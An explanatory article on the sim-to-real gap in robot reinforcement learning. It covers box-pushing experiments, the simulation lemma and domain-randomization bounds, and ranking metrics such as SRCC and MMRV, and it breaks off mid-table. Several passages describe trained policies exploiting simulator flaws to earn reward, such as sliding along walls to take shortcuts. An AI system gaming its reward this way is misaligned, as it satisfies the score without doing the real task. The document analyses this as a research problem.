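# The sim-to-real gap in robotics and reinforcement learning

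## What the sim-to-real gap is and where it comes from

Robotics researchers often train a robot's controller in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move, collide and slide. They then load the trained controller onto a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. Controllers frequently perform worse on the robot than in the simulator, and some fail outright. The term "sim-to-real gap" refers to both this loss of performance and the differences between simulator and world that cause it. Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score.

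### Training an arm to push a box

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a task in which a robot arm has to push a box across a table to a chosen spot. They built it both in a commercial physics engine and with a real Franka Emika Panda, a research arm with seven joints. The box measures 17 by 10.5 cm, and the arm pushes it with a short cylinder fixed to its hand.

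The policy is the rule, here a small neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. About twenty times a second it receives seven numbers: the two coordinates of the hand, the two coordinates and the angle of the box, and its previous two-number command. It then outputs two numbers, which shift the point the hand should move towards. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. In this task an episode lasts at most 250 steps and succeeds if the box comes within 3 cm of the goal.

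After each step the simulator returns a reward,

$$r = -\log\left(1 + \frac{d}{\delta}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the box to the goal and $\delta$ is a scaling constant. The reward is zero when the box sits exactly on the goal and grows more negative with distance. (A fixed penalty applies if the commands take the arm somewhere it cannot reach.) The network starts with random weights, so at first the arm flails. The learning algorithm records which commands led to which rewards, and adjusts the weights so that commands followed by a higher total reward become more likely. Iannotta and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps.

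The simulator represents the whole scene as a list of numbers, including positions, velocities, masses, and friction coefficients. Its physics engine calculates the forces, advances the scene by 0.005 seconds, and repeats.

A million steps on the real arm would take roughly 14 hours of continuous pushing, spread over at least 4,000 episodes, with someone putting the box back after each one. Iannotta and colleagues needed even more episodes to pick the best version of each policy. They compared 200 saved checkpoints under 50 sets of physical conditions, twice each, for another 20,000 episodes. On the physical arm, they were limited to 60 per test. A simulator can run so many episodes quickly because a reset only means writing the old values back into memory, and because thousands of copies can run in parallel. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues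 (2026) trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot on 8,192 parallel copies, completing 250 million steps in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Simulated hardware also never breaks. An untrained policy moves almost at random, and even a trained one can move violently. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) taught the same model of arm to push a wooden box. They tried policies that set the joint torques directly, but after several attempts none was safe to run close to a real table.

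### The worry in the 1990s

The problem is older than the neural networks now in use. Rodney Brooks (1991) raised it in *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, presented at the first European conference on artificial life in Paris that December. Some researchers then hoped to evolve robot programs by repeatedly generating many candidates, keeping the best and varying them. Evolution needs many trials, which pushed people towards simulators for the same reasons as today. In part of the paper, Brooks discussed the difficulties "inherent in transferring programs evolved in a simulated environment" to an actual robot. He still proposed techniques for evolving the programs of physical robots.

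In their 1995 paper *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey treated the pitfalls of naive simulation as already recognised and tested a suggested remedy, which was to validate the simulation carefully and model noise properly. They simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, using parameters they had measured. Controllers evolved in the simulation to avoid obstacles and seek light behaved in much the same way on the real robot, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. This result was encouraging, but the tasks were relatively easy to simulate because a robot avoiding obstacles rarely touches anything, whereas one pushing a box depends on contact throughout.

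### Reality gap and performance gap

Current terminology separates two things that the older phrase combined. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The dynamics part of the gap is the average difference between the next state the simulator predicts and the one that actually follows, taken over the situations and actions that occur on the real system. The perception part makes the same comparison for sensor readings. Neither part measures whether the robot completes its task.

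The performance gap belongs to one particular policy, written $\pi$:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\right|$$

Here $J$ is the policy's expected score, which the survey defines as total reward with later rewards weighted less. For most purposes, a success rate can serve as the score. Iannotta and colleagues' baseline policies succeeded in 93% of simulated episodes and 69% of real ones, a performance gap of 24 percentage points. In a harder version of the task, where the box's centre of mass also varied, the success rates were 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points.

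A policy can have a small performance gap even when its simulator has a large reality gap. If the simulated table is too slippery, the real box moves less than it did in training, but a twentieth of a second later the policy receives the box's true position and pushes again. Simulator errors about situations the policy never enters don't affect its performance. According to the survey, the world can't be replicated exactly, and it doesn't need to be as long as the policy is robust to the differences that remain.

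The drop in performance from simulation to reality can depend heavily on the kind of command the policy issues. In a 2023 box-pushing experiment, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues changed only the command type and kept the simulator, arm and box the same. With one command type based on joint velocities, the success rate went from 100% in simulation to 96% on the real arm. With plain joint positions, it fell from 87% to 4%. They think this is because position commands can jump further than the arm can travel in one control step, and simulated and real arms respond differently to a target they can't reach in time. When they replayed real commands in the simulator for a simpler reaching task, the size of the error also varied with the command type, so the choice of command changes part of the reality gap as well as the policy's sensitivity to it. But the simulator's model of the box and table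 was equally accurate in both box-pushing cases.

A small performance gap means little without the real-world success rate. If the task is to move a box, a policy that never moves it has a gap of zero because it scores the same in simulation and in the real world.

### Four sources of mismatch

The survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues sorts the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design, all four of which are present in the box task.

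**Dynamics.** Contact is the usual source of error. Real surfaces deform, and friction changes with speed as a box sticks, slips and sticks again. Simulators use approximations that take less computation, such as contact at single points or a stiff spring between the surfaces. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how the widely used engine MuJoCo softens the rule that solid bodies cannot overlap. The equations become smooth and solvable, but bodies can give a little and overlap slightly. This is harmless for many tasks, but in a tight insertion a simulated part can slide into place where the real one would jam. Measurement can correct a wrong parameter, such as a friction coefficient that is off by a third, but adjusting parameters cannot supply a mechanism that the simulator leaves out.

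**Sensing.** On the real arm, the policy gets the box's position from a vision system. Iannotta and colleagues imitated that system's inaccuracy by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 3 mm, to the simulated box position. Independent noise like this averages out over a few readings, but real sensor noise often depends on lighting, surface and motion, and persists from one reading to the next. For example, if the hand hides a corner of the box, the estimate may be a centimetre to one side for as long as the hand stays there, and the policy will push in the wrong place.

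**Actuation.** Most simulators assume that a motor delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and small commands may produce no motion. A robot hand trained in simulation to push a box therefore reaches it a little later than it did in training, and may still be pushing after the policy has commanded it to stop.

**System design** covers everything around the robot that differs between simulation and reality. Messages between the computer and a real arm take time and sometimes get lost, while communication in a simulator is close to perfect. Iannotta and colleagues allowed for uneven timing by varying the length of each simulated action between 0.04 and 0.06 seconds. Safety equipment is another cause. In the 2023 experiment, the real arm ran most commands through a smoothing filter and a limiter that caps sudden changes. The simulated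 arm had no limiter because adding one made learning much worse. As a result, the policies trained on an arm that followed their commands more closely than the real one would.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) instead sorts remedies by the part of the learning problem they address (state, action, transition or reward). *Physical AI* adds two easily overlooked mismatches. The robot may meet objects or starting positions that training never covered, and the simulator's test of success may be wrong, for instance by counting an insertion as successful when the part reaches the right depth in its socket but would not stay there.

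Training also magnifies the effect of the simulator's errors. A learning algorithm searches for whatever earns reward, and exploiting a flaw in the physics can earn reward. If the simulator pushes overlapping bodies apart with unrealistic force, for example, a policy may learn to trigger that push. Researchers call this simulator exploitation. As a result, a policy can end up relying on the situations where the simulator is least realistic.

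### What "transfer works" can mean

Papers and press releases report successful transfer in at least three senses, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Papers most often report good average performance. The 69% reported by Iannotta and colleagues is an average over three training runs and, within each test, over 60 real episodes, with five tries at each combination of three table surfaces and four box fillings. Readers cannot tell from the average alone whether a policy fails occasionally under all conditions or always fails on a particular surface. Small samples add uncertainty. Naik and colleagues trained one of their walking policies on surfaces of varying friction, and the robot did not fall in any of ten trials on wet vinyl, compared with three falls in ten for a policy without that training. A robot that falls a quarter of the time would have about a one-in-eighteen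 chance of completing ten trials without a fall.

Success after tuning on real hardware is a different achievement from success without it. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe sim-to-real work as inherently iterative. The engineer trains a policy, tests it on the robot, corrects the simulator's errors and retrains until the policy is reliable. They value fast training largely because it shortens this loop. The survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues likewise recommends adjusting the simulator after real tests and retraining. The process can be long. Before training the final 250 policies of the 2023 study, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues had trained more than 20,000 in simulation and tried more than 1,500 on the real arm, partly to match the simulator to the arm and to find safe speed limits. The 96% success rate was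 measured after all this work, so it gives little idea of how well the first policy performed.

"Zero-shot transfer" means that the policy had no further training on the real system. *Physical AI* points out that real data may still have been used to measure the simulator's parameters, reconstruct the scene or choose among checkpoints, and that trials used to choose a policy cannot also validate it.

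Success on a first real attempt is the most demanding sense. A first real attempt is the first execution of a plan on the real system. The engineers may have measured the hardware for years, but they have not yet seen this plan run on it. If a failure would destroy the machine, or if there is only one chance, they cannot average over 60 real episodes beforehand and have only the simulator's figure. For the box-pushing baseline, that figure implied failure in 7% of episodes, but the real arm failed in 31%.

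A good score in simulation also does not reliably predict which policies will transfer. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) reports another pushing task on the same model of arm, with a 75 mm puck instead of the box. The policy solved the task in simulation, but on the real arm, simulation-trained policies could not complete it without further training, even those trained with randomly varied simulator settings.

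## What theory says about acting on an imperfect model

Before first trying a plan in the real world, engineers know its success rate in simulation and need to know how much the real rate could differ. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the basic result on this question, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It derives a limit on the error over a whole task from a limit on the simulator's error in a single step. Later researchers proved versions for different kinds of error.

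### When the simulator is occasionally wrong

Suppose the simulator and the real system are in the same state and receive the same command. Each then moves to a next state, partly at random. If their probabilities for the next state nearly match, we can draw the two next states jointly so that each follows its own probabilities and the two are identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Mathematicians call this a coupling.

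Now let the same policy run in both from the same starting state. The two paths are still identical after one step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and after $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. Identical paths either both succeed or both fail, so the success rates can differ only through the paths that have separated:

$$\left|\,p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}\right| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

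With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is about 0.05 at 50 steps and 0.63 at 1,000. It is 0.22 at 250 steps, the maximum length of a box-pushing episode in Iannotta and colleagues' experiment. Their baseline policies lost 24 percentage points on the real arm. If those measured rates are exact, $\varepsilon$ must have been at least 0.0011 at some point, so a mismatch of about one step in a thousand is enough to allow a loss that large.

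Older proofs add $\varepsilon$ to the limit on the error for every step. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, and they use a two-state example to show that their bound on total reward is the best possible. The example works for success rates too. If a simulated gripper never drops a part, while the real one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dropping it at each step and cannot pick it up again, the real gripper will have dropped the part in 63% of episodes after 1,000 steps. This is exactly the limit that the overlap method gives. A gripper that can retrieve the part does better, but $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't measure recovery.

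Lobel and Parr also show that the policy that scores best in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the limit, because the simulator's score may be too low for the best real policy and too high for the chosen one. At 50 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chosen policy's real success rate is therefore within about 10 percentage points of the best policy's. At 1,000 steps with the same $\varepsilon$, there is no guarantee. When the score is total reward rather than success, an early mistake can reduce every later reward, and the standard bound grows with the square of the task's effective length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods predict fewer than ten steps ahead with a learned model.

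### When the simulator is always slightly wrong

The coupling bound is useless for a deterministic simulator with a small, constant error. If the simulator moves the box 10.0 mm at each push and the real box moves 10.1 mm, the simulated and real next states never coincide. Then $\varepsilon = 1$, and the bound allows any difference in success rates, just as it would for a large error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) makes this point and measures the error as a distance instead.

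Let $f$ be the real system's rule for getting from one state to the next, and $g$ the simulator's. Let $x$ be the real state and $y$ the simulated one, a distance $e(t)$ apart after $t$ steps. Two things contribute to the distance after the next step. The simulator makes a fresh error of at most $\delta$, and the system stretches or shrinks the existing distance by a factor of at most $L$:

$$|f(x)-g(y)| \le |f(x)-f(y)| + |f(y)-g(y)|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e(t+1) \le L\,e(t) + \delta$$

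Starting from no error, this gives $e(H) \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$. With a fresh error of 1 mm per step, the limits are:

| $L$ | after 10 steps | after 50 steps | after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.2 m | 138 m |

With $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds 10 mm, however long the task, but with $L = 1.1$ it can reach 1.2 m in 50 steps. A better simulator also helps much less when $L = 1.1$. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.1 mm lowers the maximum error for $L = 0.9$ from 10 mm to 1 mm, but for $L = 1.1$ the error can still reach 1.2 m, at step 74 instead of step 50.

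Asadi and colleagues prove their version for a fixed list of commands, where $L$ depends only on the physics. Choosing each command based on the current state changes $L$. For example, in the system $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$, the deviation from the target, $x_t$, grows by 10% per step without intervention. Replaying a list of commands worked out in the simulator leaves $L$ at 1.1. The policy $u_t = -0.2\,x_t$ turns the system into $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t$, so errors shrink. Feedback therefore keeps errors below a fixed limit instead of letting them grow, without making the simulator more accurate. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) assume this kind of shrinkage in every simulator they consider.

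Whether a 10 mm error bound is tight enough depends on the task. The box had to end within 30 mm of its goal, so any plan that gets it within 20 mm in simulation would also succeed in reality. If a robot must insert a part with 0.1 mm of clearance, the same bound doesn't guarantee success.

Feedback also has limits. It relies on sensor readings that may be late or wrong and on motors with limited force. Near a contact, $L$ can be very large, because a 2 mm shift can determine whether a box corner slides past an obstacle or catches on it. Aljalbout and colleagues list turbulence among the chaotic effects that even a perfect model would not reproduce, because small differences in the starting conditions keep growing. Some errors also break the hardware, after which feedback cannot correct them. In Xu and Tran (2026), *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up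 and Stabilization*, a policy that had learned in simulation to swing a pole upright broke the real cart's plastic wheel within about two seconds.

### Choosing the best policy in a wrong simulator

These bounds limit the size of the performance gap. Training tends to widen the gap within those limits because it selects for high simulated scores.

Suppose 1,000 policies would each succeed in 70% of real episodes. The simulator's estimate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the policy with the highest simulated score appears to succeed about 86% of the time, but it still succeeds 70% of the time on the real system. With a million policies, the largest error averages 4.9 standard deviations, and the top policy appears to succeed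 94% of the time.

Real candidates differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually still helps. If true quality and simulator error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, about half of the winner's lead is real. Assuming that errors are independent across policies also exaggerates the problem somewhat, since similar policies tend to share errors. But simulator errors need not be normally distributed. When a policy exploits a simulator's flaws, as has happened with both physics simulators and learned world models, one strange behaviour can earn an enormous undeserved score.

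Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a version of this effect that they call simulation optimisation bias. They train a policy with parameters $\theta$ on $n$ simulators, whose physical parameters $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ they draw at random from some distribution. If $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's expected score in simulator $\xi$, the bias is

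$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\xi_i)\right] - \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0$$

The bias is the winning policy's average score on the sampled simulators minus the best score any policy can achieve across the whole distribution. It can't be negative, because in every sample the winner scores at least as well as the policy that is best overall, and that policy's sample score on average equals its score across the whole distribution. Using more simulators reduces the bias, since it is harder for a policy to fit the quirks of many at once. As an example, Muratore and colleagues imagine someone being shot straight up from a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust only the spring. If that person chooses the setting using 30 random draws of the planet, the bias is about 0.9 m of height.

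They built a training method on this idea. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, trains rivals on fresh sets, and measures how far the candidate falls short of each rival on the rival's own simulators. Training continues with more simulators until a statistical upper limit on the shortfall is small enough. The resulting policies usually worked directly on two real balancing machines. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values also solved the task in simulation, but they failed in all but two trials on one machine and in every trial on the other. The method's guarantee applies only to a new system drawn from the same distribution as the training simulators, and the method doesn't test whether the real machine is such a system.

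### Why a million rehearsals may not help

The error in a simulated success rate has two parts. If $\hat p$ is the rate observed over a finite number of simulated episodes, then

$$\hat p - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat p - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}})$$

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. For a policy that succeeds in 93% of simulated episodes, like the box-pushing baseline, the standard deviation of this error is 2.6 percentage points after 100 episodes and 0.026 points after a million. The second part is model error, which does not depend on the number of episodes. A million simulated episodes would have given an almost exact estimate of the baseline's simulated success rate without reducing its shortfall on the real arm.

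The same applies to a perfect record. After a million simulated runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is below about three in a million. But if the plan has 50 steps and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the real failure rate could still be almost 5%, and another billion simulated runs would barely change that figure.

Retesting the winning policy in fresh simulated episodes removes the part of its lead that came from lucky episodes, but not the part that came from wrong physics, because the fresh episodes use the same physics. Varying the simulator helps only with errors that the variation covers. If a million simulators all treat the table as rigid, none of them tests what happens when it flexes. Measuring model error takes real runs. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes one measure, the correlation between policies' simulated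 and real scores, and points out that computing it requires real trials, whereas estimating simulation optimisation bias does not.

### What researchers have proved about domain randomization

Domain randomization means training across many simulators whose physics, delays and appearance vary at random. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as a range of simulators broad enough to include the real world. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that domain randomization can work without real training data under certain conditions.

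Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of $M$ possible worlds. The real world is one of them, but the policy is not told which. Training picks a world at random for each episode and is assumed to find the policy with the best possible average score. The policy can use the full history of the episode so far. They measure how much reward this policy loses in the real world compared with the best policy for that world. This loss differs from the performance gap because both scores come from the real world. Each step earns at most 1, so the loss over $H$ steps is at most $H$.

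Their main result for a finite set of worlds is that the loss is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $D$ limits the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Because this grows more slowly than $H$, the loss per step approaches zero in long tasks. Memory is essential, since it lets the policy work out from experience which world it is in. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the policy can go and check, and the total loss then grows only with a power of $\log H$. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the general case no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

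Part of the proof is simple. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in every world. The trained policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses across all $M$ worlds total at most $MC$. None of these losses can be negative, so its loss in the real world is also at most $MC$.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 100 worlds, $D = 10$ and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound drops below the trivial limit of $H$ only after about 2.6 billion steps, or roughly four years at the box-pushing arm's 20 steps a second. Friction and mass also vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. The bound then requires nearby worlds to give similar scores, and it divides by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If ten independent parameters must each fall within a particular tenth of their range, that probability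 is one in ten billion.

For a first attempt on the real machine, the most important assumption is that the policy can get from any state to any other, because it learns by acting and must be able to recover from its mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss can be of order $H$, the worst possible. For example, one of two levers might finish the job while the other wrecks the machine. If the left lever is the good one in half the simulators, and no earlier observation reveals which half the real machine belongs to, no amount of training can produce a policy that is safe in both cases.

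Hu and colleagues later relaxed some of the other conditions. They study continuous linear systems with noisy sensors and train for the worst simulator in the set instead of the average one. The loss is then of order $\sqrt{\delta_{\mathscr{E}} H}$, where $\delta_{\mathscr{E}}$ measures the complexity of the set of simulators. They no longer need a good chance of drawing a simulator close to reality, but the real system must still belong to the set.

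In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate a linear system from $N$ real experiments and randomize over models within that estimate's margin of error. The performance gap between the resulting controller and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, the best possible rate. When experiments are few, designing for the worst case works better because it can stabilize the system from a rough estimate.

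Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, fit the range of simulators to recordings of the real system. With enough data, the fit converges on the true parameters, provided that the simulator can represent the real system and the recordings include situations that tell the parameters apart. More recordings of the same situations will not distinguish parameters that those situations leave ambiguous. For example, recordings of a box moving slowly may not show how its friction changes at higher speeds. If the simulator lacks a mechanism altogether, the fit converges on the closest approximation that the simulator can represent.

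Safety needs separate treatment because a policy can meet a safety limit on average across the simulators and still violate it on the real system. *SPiDR* (2025) derives a pessimistic bound on how much training can underestimate such violations.

### The numbers that theory does not supply

None of these results gives $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ or $L$ for a particular robot and task. $L$ is the easiest to investigate. The derivation above also works with the simulator's stretching factor in place of the real system's, so engineers can start two simulated copies a millimetre apart, run the same policy on both and see whether they drift apart. However, a finite number of these tests can only estimate $L$, and the bound requires its worst-case value.

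Finding $\delta$ requires real measurements. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) shows how to use data to bound the simulator's error for every state and command, with a stated probability that the bound holds. The bound depends on a constant for how fast things can change between neighbouring states, which is hard to provide where contact begins or ends.

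Estimating $\varepsilon$ can take little time in ordinary operation. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an event the simulator leaves out, such as a slip, then about 3,000 independent real steps without one give 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.001. The box-pushing arm takes that many steps in two and a half minutes. But the steps must come from the situations the plan will encounter. If a machine's first real attempt is also its first time in those situations, $\varepsilon$ can't be estimated this way beforehand.

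A policy with a weak bound can still work, because the bounds describe the worst case. The box-pushing policies usually succeeded on the real arm. Fujinami and colleagues say that it is poorly understood how much model error domain randomization can tolerate. Xu and Tran found too little theory to guide their choice of training methods, so they compared the methods by experiment.

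## The same policy tested in the simulator and on the robot

Researchers can measure the performance gap directly with paired trials, in which the same policy runs from matched starting conditions in the simulator and on the real robot. To match the conditions, Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, projected the outlines of simulated objects into the camera view of a real table and placed the real objects on them. Because the policy is identical in both runs, a difference in outcome comes either from a mismatch between simulator and reality or from chance. A real robot can succeed once and then fail from what looks like the same start.

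Paired trials can show whether several policies rank in the same order in the simulator as on the robot, and whether success in a simulated run predicts success in the matching real run. Most studies report only the ranking.

### Two measures of how well a simulator orders policies

The first measure is the correlation between the policies' simulated and real success rates. It equals 1 when the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when they have no linear relation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) named it the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). Some later papers also report the Spearman correlation, which uses only the policies' ranks.

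The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts ordering mistakes by how much they matter. For each policy $i$, we look for every policy $j$ that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference between their real success rates $R_i$ and $R_j$. MMRV is the average of these worst mistakes over all $N$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

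Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator orders the two policies wrongly and 0 otherwise. The following invented example has four policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Correlation with real rates | | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |

Simulator 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.10, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/4 = 0.05, although none of its success rates is off by more than 10 points. Simulator 1 halves every success rate, which puts policy A 40 points too low, but it still gets a perfect score on both measures. A laboratory choosing which policy to develop further could reasonably prefer simulator 1 because it ranks the policies correctly. Kadian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge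 a simulator mainly by whether comparisons made in it hold on the robot.

Both measures also depend on the real success rates, which are usually noisier than the simulated ones. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated trials per configuration but only 20 real ones. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured rate over 20 trials has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A weak correlation can therefore come from too few real trials or from a poor simulator.

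### Navigation in a scanned laboratory and in six homes

Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room in 3D and imported the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They then tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in both the real room and its replica. The robot had to reach set points without getting stuck on obstacles. With the Habitat settings used for a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, so a policy's success in simulation was a poor predictor of its success on the real robot.

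Much of the problem was that policies exploited the simulator. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real one stopped. Policies trained with reinforcement learning used this sliding to get around obstacles and take shortcuts through space that a real robot cannot cross. Kadian and colleagues searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation between simulated and real results, and a few simple changes raised it to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short paths, the tuned simulator put 5 of 36 policy pairs in the wrong order, down from 9. Because the search used real results to choose the settings, 0.844 may overstate how well the tuned simulator would rank new policies.

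*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of controlling a robot sent to find objects such as a couch or a toilet in six homes it had never seen. One was an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into movements. The other was a modular system that builds a labelled overhead map of the home, which a learned component uses to choose where to explore. The paper reports that success fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes for the end-to-end network, but rose from 81% to 90% for the modular system. The end-to-end network had adapted to simulated images, which differ from real ones, while the modular system's exploration component does not take images as input. Some failures in simulation also came from faults in the 3D scans, which the real homes did not have.

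However, the 77% and 23% come from different versions of the end-to-end network. Gervet and colleagues first tried four versions in one real home and its simulated replica, with ten real episodes each. The versions succeeded in 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of episodes in the replica, and in 0%, 0%, 10% and 30%, respectively, in the real home. The correlation between the simulated and real success rates is about −0.91, and the MMRV is 0.275. The version that scored 77% on the simulated benchmark was one of the two that failed every real episode. For the six-home test, they chose the version that had done best in the real home, although it had scored only 48% on the benchmark.

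In the replicated home, the modular system had similar success rates in simulation (80%) and reality (90%), but it failed in different episodes. Its real failures across the homes came mostly from depth sensor errors, which mirrors and television screens can cause. Simulated benchmarks usually omit such errors by assuming perfect depth readings.

### Five policies on a low-cost arm

Hickok's study gives enough detail to compare outcomes run by run. Hickok built a simulated copy of the SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and of its surroundings. The study tested five policies that had no training data from the real set-up. Four are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Hickok fine-tuned them only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth is an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1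 Sol, writes code to plan and place objects and calls Galaxea 0.5, one of the other four policies, to grasp them.

Each policy attempted the same 45 table layouts once in simulation and once on the real arm. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and an MMRV of 0. A random ordering of five policies would match the real one 1 time in 120. But the 95% confidence interval for the MMRV extends to 0.169, because 45 runs per policy leave the success rates uncertain.

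Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The totals and agreement rates that Hickok reports determine how the individual pairs came out:

| Policy | Simulated successes | Real successes | Both | Only in simulation | Only on the real arm | Simulated successes repeated on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 28 | 10 | 1 | 74% |
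| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 11 | 5 | 63% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 32% |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 32% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 64% |
| All 225 pairs | 126 | 79 | 69 | 57 | 10 | 55% |

In 57 pairs the policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the real arm, and in 10 pairs it failed in simulation but succeeded on the real arm. The real run succeeded in 55% of the pairs where the simulated run succeeded and 10% of those where it failed. The simulated result therefore helped predict the real one, but even after a simulated success, the odds of a real success were only slightly better than even.

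Depending on the policy, the simulator and robot runs had the same outcome in 56% to 91% of layouts. These figures overstate the match between simulator and robot, because two runs can also agree by chance. MolmoAct2-SO101, the weakest policy, had the 91% agreement, but it failed both times in 34 of the 41 layouts where its runs agreed. With success rates that low, chance alone would produce about 68% agreement. For GR00T N1.7, chance would produce 47% agreement, compared with the 56% observed.

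Some of the mismatch came from errors in the simulation that better measurements could correct. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place, and Hickok thinks this largely explains the low real success rates on the bin tasks. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size. But the bin tasks account for only about half of the lost successes, and the combined success rate on the other three kinds of task still fell from 49% to 32%. The real arm also stood in surroundings that did not appear in the training data.

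### Where the policies were trained

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs a simulated scene from a video. Some of its simulated success rates are far below the real ones, so Hickok's advice to treat simulated rates as an upper bound does not apply to every simulator. Across seven tasks, with three or five policies on each, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018.

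The large underestimates occurred on three tasks for which Ranawaka and colleagues had fine-tuned the policies on 50 real demonstrations each. Those policies had an average success rate of 50% on the real robot and 14% in simulation. One of them, π0, stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. On the other four tasks, general-purpose policies without further training averaged 49% on the real robot and 47% in simulation. The first three tasks were also harder, so this comparison alone does not show that fine-tuning caused the difference.

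Another of their experiments is a better test because it holds the tasks and models fixed. They fine-tuned two models, π0 and π0.5, on each of the three harder tasks, using either simulated or real demonstrations. The averages over the six combinations of model and task were:

| Fine-tuning data | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
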